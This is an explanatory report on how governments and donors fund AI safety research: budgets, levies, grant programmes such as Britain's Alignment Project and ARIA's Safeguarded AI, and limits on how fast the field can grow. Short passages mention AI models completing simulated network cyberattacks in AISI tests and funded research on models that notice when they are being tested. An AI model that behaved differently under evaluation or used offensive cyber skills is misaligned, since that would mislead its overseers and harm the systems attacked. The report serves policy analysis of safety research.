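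In March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. About 20 crore of that, or 0.2 percent, was for "safe and trusted AI", while computing power got more than 200 times as much.

| Country | Body or programme | Sum | Period | Mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI, June 2025 | £240 million | Several years | The institute's running costs, tests and grants |
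| Britain | AISI, October 2026 | £120 million | Single sum | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Britain | Alignment Project, 2025–26 | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Several years | Research grants |
| Britain | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years | Teams working towards a set technical goal |
| United States | CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | One year | Running costs and tests |
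| United States | All AI work at NIST, 2026 (includes CAISI) | $56 million | One year | Research, measurement and standards |
| United States | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | $20 million | Several years | Research grants |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | C$50 million | Five years | The institute and research |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, 2025 | A$29.9 million | Several years | The institute |
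| EU | AI Office | About $10 million | Several years | Outside help with evaluations |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, 2022 | S$50 million | Several years | A research centre |
| India | Safe and trusted AI, 2024 | About 20 crore rupees ($2.5 million) | Five years | Research projects and tools |

The rows overlap in places, so nobody should add up the column. Some of AISI's money, for example, pays for its grants.

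### Counting grants one by one

Another way to measure the field is to add up individual grants. A dataset published in July 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, new organisations and important papers. Each entry has a date, a source and the compiler's level of confidence. The listed grants total about $764 million.

In the dataset, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Until then, the field had depended heavily on a single donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The first national AI safety institutes appeared in 2023, and Britain alone put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI.

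The finding is only about new money, though. The government entries add up to roughly $339 million, or 44 percent of the total since 2005, so private donors have still given more overall. More than two-thirds of the government money is British, and without it governments would still look like minor funders.

Grant totals also depend on how they are counted. Open Philanthropy's total is $177 million if one adds up its listed grants and about $305 million if one uses its published yearly totals. The compiler kept the two figures separate to avoid counting the same money twice. Other entries aren't really grants. Canada's $36.5 million entry matches the whole five-year budget of its institute. Comparing that with money a foundation has already paid out makes governments look more generous than they have been so far.

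Funders may also fail to deliver the money they promise. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, spoke of giving away about $160 million when it launched in 2022. The dataset lists $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety before the exchange collapsed that November. A government is much less likely to go bankrupt, but it can drop a funding promise after an election.

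The data also leaves out a lot of funding. The British entry covers the original £100 million and the Alignment Project but not the £240 million from 2025. The data includes no Asian government as a funder, although Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India all have safety institutes. It also omits salaries at AI companies and most ordinary university grants. The compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones, which accounts for some of the apparent growth.

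The list seems to leave out a lot of funding. For example, it contains only about $1 million of grants for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but the same compiler counted 657 papers on the subject posted in 2025. Even if all the money had gone to that year's papers, it would come to about $1,600 per paper. Companies, university salaries and general grants must have paid for nearly all of this research.

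### Compared with private money

Open Philanthropy, the largest private donor, gave about $28 million for technical AI safety research in 2024, down from a peak of nearly $82 million in 2021. AISI's £60 million to £80 million a year (about $80 million to $107 million) now roughly matches or exceeds that peak. CAISI's $10 million is well below even Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure. Companies have set up a joint grant scheme, the AI Safety Fund, but the dataset records only $9.2 million from it in two rounds.

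Investors have put about $268 million into start-ups that sell AI safety and security products. They expect a return, so they fund things that customers will pay for, such as software that blocks attacks on a company's chatbot. They don't fund research that mostly benefits people who aren't customers.

All these sums are much smaller than what companies spend on AI itself. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent well over $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, at least 30,000 times CAISI's budget. Much of that spending was for AI data centres.

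The comparison is striking but not very fair, because a data centre mostly serves customers and nobody thinks safety research should cost as much as the product. The companies also do their own safety work, but they rarely report its cost separately. It would be more useful to compare what each company spends on research to make its models more capable with what it spends on making them safe, but outsiders can't do that at present.

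### What people have asked for

Most requests in Washington concern CAISI and are modest by the standards of American science funding. In April 2026 a group of advocacy organisations, universities and software companies asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a figure. The largest sum anyone has formally put before the committee is Obernolte's $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American.

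The Federation of American Scientists has put more emphasis on the direction of research, and wants the government to set priorities. This addresses a weakness in requests that specify only an amount, since an agency could spend $100 million on tests that companies already run for themselves.

In Australia, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has called for up to A$100 million a year. At that maximum, each year's funding would be more than three times the total announced for the country's institute. No Australian company builds the most advanced models, so the usual argument for paying to study them is that Australians use these products and will suffer if they fail. But research results spread between countries as easily as between companies, so a smaller country, like a company, is tempted to let others pay.

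An international laboratory is one response to that temptation. Supporters often take as their model CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Its member states contribute according to their national income and together provide more than a billion Swiss francs a year. A similar body for AI safety could buy more computing power than most countries could afford alone, and no single government or company would own the results. But it would be slow to set up, and members would have to agree on how powerful a model it would be allowed to train, because a laboratory with enough computing power to study the most advanced systems could also build one.

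In the best-known request, a May 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They had made the same request in a draft the previous autumn. Their main evidence that safety was neglected was an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of publications about AI concerned it. They thought governments could supplement ordinary grants with prizes and promises to buy future results.

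The rule would cost companies far more than anything governments have considered. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI research would owe $3.3 billion, over four times the total value of all the grants in the dataset since 2005.

The rule has had little visible effect on budgets. India's 0.2 percent came two months before the article, and the plan still emphasizes computing power. In the United States, lawmakers capped CAISI at less than a fifth of NIST's AI money in 2026. OpenAI had already tried something similar. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The commitment was voluntary, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both team leaders had left.

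### Trying the one-third rule on a real budget

NIST's AI budget is a good test of the one-third threshold because it lists CAISI separately. If only CAISI's work counts as safety research, NIST spent $11 million of its $56 million AI budget on safety in 2026, or 20 percent. That was $7.7 million less than the $18.7 million needed to reach a third. The 2027 request would give CAISI $27 million of $73 million, or 37 percent, which is above the $24.3 million threshold.

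Whether NIST meets the target depends on what counts as safety. NIST describes its other AI work as measuring how well systems perform and how reliable and secure they are. Someone who regards reliability and security as part of safety could say that NIST met the target years ago. A stricter definition might exclude CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models and its reports on the state of the industry. If half of CAISI's $27 million qualified, the share would be 18 percent, and NIST would miss the target even after the increase.

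The British package has the same problem on a larger scale. A third of £700 million is about £233 million. AISI's £120 million is just over half of that, while the £415 million for "AI Security" is far above it, so correct figures could be used to argue either that the package reaches a third or that it falls short.

A funder could also meet the target without doing any more safety research. If NIST had kept CAISI at $11 million in 2026 and cut its other AI work from $45 million to $22 million, CAISI's share would have risen to a third. The cut would have made nothing safer, and the country would have lost $23 million of measurement research that probably did some good. Reclassifying an existing project as safety research would be even easier.

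Critics' more basic complaint is that a third is an arbitrary number. Economists would say that a funder should move money between uses until the last pound does equal good in each, and there's no reason for this to happen at the same share everywhere. A hospital service that pays for research on scheduling software needs little safety research, while an agency that trains a powerful general-purpose model might sensibly spend over half its budget on safety. The estimate of 1 to 3 percent of publications suggests that the share was low, but it supports a target of 10 percent as well as it supports a third.

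This objection is right, but the alternatives are arbitrary too. Obernolte admitted that nobody knew how much CAISI needed, which applies to his $100 million as much as to the bill's $20 million. A share has the advantage of growing with the rest of the budget. The $20 million a year in the House bill would stay the same until 2032 whatever happened to AI, and inflation would reduce its value.

The Human Genome Project also set a precedent for fixing a share in advance. When the American government began funding it in 1990, it set aside 3 percent of the budget, later 5 percent, for research on the ethical, legal and social consequences. Nobody derived those percentages from a theory either, but they gave a new field a steady income, so its researchers didn't have to compete with gene sequencing for money each year. However, the sponsors of a large research programme will accept a deduction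 of 5 percent much more readily than a deduction of a third.

The most defensible way to set a budget is probably to start with the work to be done. NIST's request does this in outline, giving a number of posts, a sum for each task and a number of reports. People can then debate whether eight reports a year are enough when developers release new models every few months. Safety's share of spending is still a useful check. India's 0.2 percent would look low to almost anyone, even without agreement on the right figure or a precise definition of safety.

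### Who would pay?

Nearly all the government money described so far comes from general taxation. This fits the argument that safety research is a public good, since the people who benefit are more or less the people who pay. It also means the research doesn't rely on AI companies for funding. But the money has to be approved in the budget every year. The president asked for more than twice CAISI's budget, and leading members of the science committee from both parties were sympathetic, but two months into the financial year CAISI was still waiting for the money.

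A levy on AI developers would put the cost on those who create the risk. If the companies selling the most advanced models in a country had a combined revenue of $50 billion a year there, a 0.2 percent levy would raise $100 million. The companies would probably pass some of it on to their customers, but this would add at most 4 cents to a $20 monthly subscription.

The hard part is deciding what to base the levy on. A levy on revenue is simple to collect, but it treats a company that sells a harmless translation tool like one that sells a powerful agent. It also raises nothing from developers who give their models away, though those models can also be misused. A levy on the computing power used in training would fall on the largest models, from which many researchers expect the worst risks. Companies could avoid it by training abroad, unless it applied to every large model sold in the country,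 wherever it was trained.

Britain already runs a levy of this kind for gambling. Since April 2025 licensed operators have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the money goes to research, through the national research funder, and the rest to prevention and treatment. Before that, operators made voluntary donations, and some researchers refused the money because they didn't want to depend on the industry they were studying. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project resembles the older arrangement. OpenAI decided whether to give and how much, and it can decide not to give again. With a levy, parliament makes those decisions. (A levy could also pay for civil society groups to take part in rule-making, but that raises separate questions about who should receive it.)

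Fees are different because a company pays for a service it receives, such as having a regulator check its product. The American nuclear regulator recovers nearly all of its budget this way. Fees could pay for testing each new AI model before release, and the total collected would rise automatically with the number of models. They are a poor way to fund open-ended research, since a developer can fairly object to paying more for its test to support university research on a different problem. Fees can also give the industry influence. For example, the American drug regulator negotiates with drug companies every five years over the fees and how quickly it will review their products.

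Fines could sensibly top up a research fund that has another regular source of income. They cost law-abiding companies nothing, and under the AI Act the European Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But a laboratory can't hire people on five-year contracts with money that may never arrive. If enforcement worked perfectly, there would be no fines and the research would stop. An agency funded by fines would also have a reason to look for the breaches that bring in the largest fines.

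Governments that already subsidise AI companies could attach conditions to the money. The October 2026 package included another £60 million for Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. If each company had to spend a tenth of what it received on safety research and publish the results, that would produce £6 million of research at no extra cost to the taxpayer. But the condition would apply only to companies that want public money, and the largest developers would turn it down because they can raise far more from private investors.

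## How does public money become safety research?

Once a government has set aside money for safety research, someone has to choose the questions and the researchers. Britain has tried three methods since 2023: research by the staff of its AI Security Institute (AISI), grants to outsiders, and a mission programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Canada leaves the choice of projects to a research charity. The United States has split the cost of a grant programme with a private donor and lends researchers computing power.

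### Research inside government

AISI's in-house research involves no grant applications. The institute's staff choose what to test within the remit ministers set, and much of their work is trying to make the most advanced AI models do dangerous things. They often get access to a model before its public release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit them with finding dozens of vulnerabilities at that stage, when developers can still fix them before anyone exploits them.

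Several of AISI's published results concern cyberattacks. One set of tests consists of 95 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Another test uses a simulated company network, where a model has to carry out every step of an attack without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish such a simulation, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI concluded that the skill was a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. If so, other developers' models will probably acquire it too. But AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond. Finishing a simulation is therefore good evidence that a model can attack a poorly guarded network, but much weaker evidence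 that it could break into a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

These tests measure what a model can do alone. AISI also commissioned a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps people, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges, half of them with AI tools. The trial focused on less skilled attackers, who might succeed only with AI's help.

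AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, which several other governments' institutes now use. It can also speak to ministers directly and get a hearing that a professor with a research grant rarely would. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

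The early tests depend on companies handing over their models, and no British law obliges them to. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said that these were American companies and that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, AISI had gone 17 days without access.

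*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal power to demand models among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. It adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't oblige a company to act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's. A new law could require developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but this would solve only part of the problem, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. If the US government told an American developer not to share a model, the developer might release it later in Britain, or not at all.

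### An open call for alignment research

The Alignment Project, the largest grant programme run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), opened on 30 July 2025. AISI had already chosen its two questions, how to control AI systems and how to align them. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first form to 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on what the project would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. AISI required each proposal to be relevant, feasible, original and of practical use, and its team to be capable of delivering it.

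The AI Security Institute reported receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries by the 10 September deadline. Reviewers shortlisted 101 of them. The timetable allowed a week for this assessment, and the applications would have totalled nearly a million words if every applicant had used the full word allowance.

Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its proposal with the help of an AISI "research sponsor". A separate panel scored the full applications without the sponsor, because someone who has helped design a project may end up arguing for it. A selection board made the final decisions. Sixty projects won funding, roughly one in 13 of the applicants and six in ten of those shortlisted.

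One of the winners is LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. It is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to act as little as possible on its own initiative, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.

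The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each, though some of that comes as computing power. The grants cover all eligible costs, which include salaries but not lobbying. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its progress, so a small organisation needs savings to get through the first weeks. Start-ups may instead get venture capital in exchange for a share of the company.

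The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that AISI funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Applicants pointed out that universities can't recruit that quickly. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their plans. It was evidently flexible, since the Tübingen project on models that notice when they are being tested will run for two years.

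Researchers own what they produce but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others. They may need a funder's permission to publish, depending on the project and who is paying. Some secrecy is sensible, because a new way around a model's safeguards is dangerous until developers have blocked it. But part of the economic case for public funding is that anyone can use the results, and that case would be weaker if a funder could delay publication for commercial reasons.

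It is too early to judge the programme by its results, and it is unclear whether there will be another round. In February 2026 the UK government promised one for the summer, and the AI Security Institute gave the same date on its website. The institute later announced, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

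AISI's workload may have been part of the reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its most important asset and should not be overstretched. The figures give this some support. AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, and it had to help with 101 shortlisted proposals and then hold regular calls with the winning teams. A separate funding agency could take over the paperwork, but it would still have to find advisers with the same expertise, and few people have it.

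### One goal, several teams

At ARIA, a programme director sets the agenda by choosing a technical goal, dividing the work into parts and looking for teams to do each one. Safeguarded AI began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who wanted AI systems to come with numerical safety guarantees like those ARIA says people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was also to show that such systems could bring economic benefits in safety-critical industries.

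Suppose an AI system is to run part of an electricity grid. Experts first write a mathematical model of the grid, then a precise list of what must never happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI system proposes a way to control the grid, with a proof that, in the model, the forbidden events won't happen or will be sufficiently unlikely. A much simpler program checks the proof, so the operators don't have to trust the AI system, only the checker, the list and the model. The model is the weak point, because if it leaves out storms that bring down two lines at once, such a storm could cause a blackout even though the proof is valid.

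ARIA divided the programme into the mathematical language and tools, the machine learning, and the applications. University mathematicians and computer scientists did much of the theoretical work, and ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists a few independent researchers. ARIA wanted a single organisation to do the machine learning, and its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered £18 million for this, almost a third of the programme's £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids.

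ARIA then cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. He thought companies would soon produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every bid. When he mentioned this to colleagues shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested cancelling the award immediately, and the chief executive agreed soon afterwards.

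Few public funders could have changed course so quickly, and if Dalrymple's forecast was right, he saved £18 million that would have achieved very little. But a handful of people made the decision, and teams that had spent months on their bids could no longer compete for the money. An independent review might have slowed the process without changing the outcome, but it would have given the public a second opinion on the forecast behind a decision about almost a third of the budget.

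The programme now concentrates on the tools, and ARIA has shifted the applications towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favourite idea for a first demonstration was a firewall mathematically proven to work, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The tools will be open source, and he hoped that AI companies would use them to make their next models better at formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win", because better models would make the tools more useful. People who worry that safety research speeds up AI development would call it a subsidy for AI companies. Which view is right depends on whether skill at writing proofs helps people check AI systems more than it helps companies build stronger ones, which nobody has measured.

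### Handing the choice to an outside body

The Canadian government runs the research programme of its AI Safety Institute through CIFAR, a charity that supports researchers across many disciplines. CIFAR gets money from the federal government and two provinces, and from foundations, companies and individuals. Two academics, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, direct the programme. This arrangement gives ministers less direct control over which projects are chosen, and it means the government doesn't have to build its own grants office.

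In February 2026 CIFAR contributed four projects to the Alignment Project. Each gets computing power, expert advice and C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The programme has 16 projects in total (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The four grants come to C$660,000 in their first year, so the $1M in the headline presumably includes some extensions or other support.

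Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta leads one of the four, on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in a million conversations, a tester who tries 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million conversations without a failure. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would fail about 100 times daily. Statisticians in other fields have tools for estimating the probability of very rare events from much smaller samples, and Jiang wants to adapt them to language models.

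Three of the four project leaders, including Jiang, already held CIFAR chairs in AI, which is unsurprising because CIFAR has given these chairs to many of the country's best AI researchers. But a charity that knows its own community well may be slower to find people outside it. AISI's open call was better suited to attracting newcomers, though AISI had to read more than 800 applications to choose 60.

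### Sharing costs and computers in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, helped pay for it. University teams applied, and NSF ran the competition with its usual review by outside scientists. The partners planned to spend $20 million, and the first awards came to $10.9 million that autumn.

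Under the call, NSF would not fund research that made a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. A team that reduced a self-driving car's accidents by improving its overall accuracy would not qualify, while a team that enabled the car to recognise an unfamiliar situation and stop might. This is one of the few attempts by a public funder to address the overlap between safety and capability in its rules. The distinction is hard to apply in borderline cases, since a car that can stop in unfamiliar situations is also a better product, but the condition at least requires applicants to explain what their work adds.

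NSF took a second set of proposals in January 2024, and the programme appears to have ended after that. The arrangement let a private donor use NSF's reviewers and university contacts, and it gave NSF extra money for a subject it might otherwise have neglected. It also made the programme depend on two organisations, either of which could change its priorities.

Some researchers need computers more than money. The National AI Research Resource, which NSF and other agencies launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers time on government supercomputers and credits for commercial cloud services and AI models. Applicants describe their project and what it needs, and reviewers match them with a suitable machine or service. Safe and trustworthy AI was among the first priorities, but the pilot also supports work on subjects such as health and the environment. An expert task force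 had proposed spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years. By 2025, when NSF began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre, Congress hadn't provided anything close to that amount.

The pilot relied heavily on companies. Nvidia promised support it valued at $30 million, Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models. Such gifts let academics run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford. But a researcher with free credits can usually only send questions to a commercial model, not examine its internal workings, which much alignment research requires.

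### What could company money change?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, enough for 12 of the 60 projects at their average size. Microsoft joined the project's coalition at the same time as OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon had been members from the start, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. All four companies build or sell AI, so the projects they help fund may produce results that affect their business.

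A company that helps fund research might steer grants away from work that could embarrass it. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reported OpenAI's assurance that its money would affect how many projects won, but not which ones. This is plausible for the first round, because AISI had set the questions and closed applications months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. If AISI ranks the applications and OpenAI's money only funds projects further down the list, OpenAI has no influence on the ranking.

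But AISI's guidance also lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. A company could use this right to pick the shortlisted projects it liked and leave the rest to the other funders. Its money might still increase the total amount of research, but the selection would tilt towards its interests. The funders of some projects are already public, since the Tübingen institute named the British government and CIFAR announced its own four projects. If AISI published the funders of all 60 projects, along with any scores that companies gave, outsiders could check whether the selection favoured companies' interests.

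Some of the programme's seven advisers have ties to AI companies or grant winners. One works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another is Bengio, whose organisation LawZero won a grant. The application guidance gives advisers no role in choosing projects, and AISI would struggle to find experts without such ties in a field this small. But AISI told applicants only that it would "consider" conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. A published rule that anyone with a conflict must take no part in the decision would be more reassuring.

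Company money could also affect which questions a programme covers. Both of the Alignment Project's main questions are about AI systems doing things that their makers don't want. Companies also want answers to these questions, since a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. They have less reason to pay for research on whether their published safety claims are true, or on when a developer should stop training a model. AISI set the questions, and nothing suggests that the companies dictated them. Still, a fund that depends on gifts from AI companies will find it easier to raise money for research that those companies want.

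Company funding could bias safety research. Reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found that company-funded trials report favourable results more often than other trials do. The comparison is imperfect because a drug company usually tests its own product and helps design the trial, whereas the Alignment Project pools money from many sources and lets researchers propose their own studies. The risk is greatest where a project tests a particular company's model. A simple safeguard would be to pay for those projects entirely from public funds and use the companies' gifts for mathematics and other basic research.

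### Who decides what counts as safety?

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. A few months later the American government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

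Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, was among those who objected. He worried that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, and that a range of harms to people would go unaddressed unless another body took them on. Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change and that the new name was the logical next step.

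The two parts of the government's position are hard to reconcile. One of the institute's first published findings, in early 2024, was an example of racial bias in an image generator. The government had no need to rule out such work unless the institute was going to stop doing it, which would be a change. Kyle's reply is more convincing for the rest of the institute's research, most of which has always concerned dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The institute also pays for alignment research, which goes well beyond what most people would understand by "security".

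The boundary affects outside researchers too. AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that work on data privacy was eligible only if they could link it to safety and security risks. The project's first question refers to "risks to our collective security", which fits an AI system that sabotages a power station better than one that rejects job applicants because of their names. A sociologist who studies hiring discrimination could try to present it as a security risk, but would probably do better to apply elsewhere.

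A good argument for the narrower remit is that an institute with limited staff should do work that few others can. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires secret knowledge and, ideally, access to the model before release, and few organisations besides a government have both. University researchers can study bias in a hiring system with invented CVs and an ordinary account.

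But this argument is about who should do the research, and someone still has to pay for it. The people a biased hiring system rejects aren't its customers, so the economic case for public funding is stronger for research on hiring bias than for research on many faults that annoy paying users. If the government wanted AISI not to study bias, it could have moved the money to a research council or an equality regulator at the same time.

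Canada defines safety research differently. In November 2025 CIFAR's safety programme set up two research networks, one on fake evidence in court cases and the other on linguistic inequality, neither of which would be an obvious choice for a security institute. British ministers have also talked about more than security since the change of name. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called advanced AI a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). But the large sums that the Treasury announced later that month under "AI Security" went to AISI, biosecurity and cyber defence.

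## Would a large and fast increase be well spent?

A research field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can spend well. A government can double a budget in a year, but the number of experienced researchers grows more slowly. Even modest sums can be hard to spend. In 2025, for example, NIST left about a quarter of its AI money uncommitted. Anyone who wants a much larger budget for AI safety therefore has to explain who would do the extra research and what resources they would use.

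### What is in short supply?

The number of people working on technical AI safety research roughly doubled in three years, from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Another 500 or so worked on policy and other non-technical subjects in 2025. These estimates come from listing the organisations in the field and adding up their full-time equivalent staff.

A list of organisations misses many university researchers who work on safety part of the time. A tracker of the literature contains 954 safety papers for 2026, and only 150 are linked to a known safety organisation or funder. Some of the other researchers could probably do more safety work if someone paid for it, so the field has more room to grow than the figure of 600 suggests.

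AI safety research has plenty of beginners. Training programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, although some will attend more than one programme or go into policy. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, yet often leave places empty. The field is probably short of applicants whom the programmes consider ready and of experienced people to supervise them. More money for fellowships would do little to relieve either shortage in the short run.

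Britain's Alignment Project gives a rough idea of the supply of promising proposals. It funded 60 of the 101 it shortlisted, and at the average grant of £450,000 the other 41 would have cost about £18 million. The programme could therefore have spent two-thirds more without funding anything outside its shortlist. That is a good argument for a larger second round, but little evidence of what a budget ten times the size would buy.

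Funders can buy computing power more easily than they can hire people. Early access to the strongest models is harder to buy because companies decide who gets it. The journalist Mink describes early access combined with large computing budgets as a possible advantage for the leading companies. Outside researchers can examine every part of an openly available model, but those models trail the best closed ones by some months. A bigger grant doesn't give these researchers early access to the closed models unless it comes with a law or an agreement on access.

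### The doubling of American medical research

Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. The growth then stopped, and inflation began to reduce what the budget could buy. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen saw no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research and thought the doubling had made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

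During the boom, universities expanded and hired many young scientists on "soft money", salaries that last only as long as the grants. Those scientists then needed grants of their own. NIH received about 34,700 applications for research project grants in 2003 and funded 30 percent of them. In 2006 it received about 45,700 and funded 20 percent. It also made fewer awards, but if applications had stayed at the 2003 level, the success rate would still have been about 26 percent. More than half of the fall came from the extra applicants, many of whom the boom had helped to train.

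A sudden increase can cause problems even if it is permanent. Suppose a funder spends £100 million a year on four-year grants that each cost £1 million a year. It has 100 grants running and can award 25 new ones each year as old ones end. If its budget doubles overnight, it can award 125 grants in the first year, but only 25 in each of the next three, because the first year's winners are still using the money. Someone who finishes a doctorate in the second year then has a much smaller chance of getting a grant than someone who finished a year earlier. If the budget instead rises by £25 million a year for four years, the funder can award 50 grants every year, and can continue at that rate afterwards.

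This arithmetic applies to AI safety as much as to medicine, but the other lessons from the NIH doubling apply less well. Freeman and Van Reenen couldn't observe what would have happened without the doubling, so nobody knows how much better or worse the research would have been. NIH also dominated its field, and a biologist who lost a grant had few other places to go, whereas a safety researcher can often find work at an AI company. This makes losing a grant easier on the researcher, but the public may then have paid to train the company's staff.

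### Research or higher pay?

Most research spending goes on salaries, and new scientists take years to train. A government that tries to increase research quickly may therefore end up paying more for the same people. If it raises its salary budget by 20 percent and pay rises by 8 percent as a result, it gets only 11 percent more work. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used American survey data on wages and found that public research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in defence-related specialities such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies that received no public money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

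A later study of defence research is more encouraging. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, reports that Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that a 10 percent rise in publicly funded research led to 4.3 percent more private research. They used data on industries across the OECD countries and on individual French firms. Because governments might fund industries that were about to grow anyway, the economists relied on predicted changes in defence spending. Research employment rose too, according to the abstract quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, so higher pay can't explain the whole increase. Goolsbee could still be right that pay rises in the specialities where people are scarcest.

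Companies set the market rate for pay in AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for a few stars at companies. An extra $100 million a year of public money is far too little to raise pay across the industry, but it could raise pay among safety specialists. It comes to about $167,000 for each of the 600 technical safety researchers, and employers competing for the best-known of them could easily spend much of it on raises.

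Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking that universities would train more. For AI safety, this supports funding doctoral places and paying experienced researchers to supervise, even though the benefit comes later.

### What public research has produced

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) estimated that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies. NIH committees rank applications against others in the same batch, while separate institutes, each with its own budget, decide how far down the rankings they can fund. Two equally good proposals can therefore get different decisions depending on their batch and institute. Azoulay's team used these differences to estimate the effect of the extra money.

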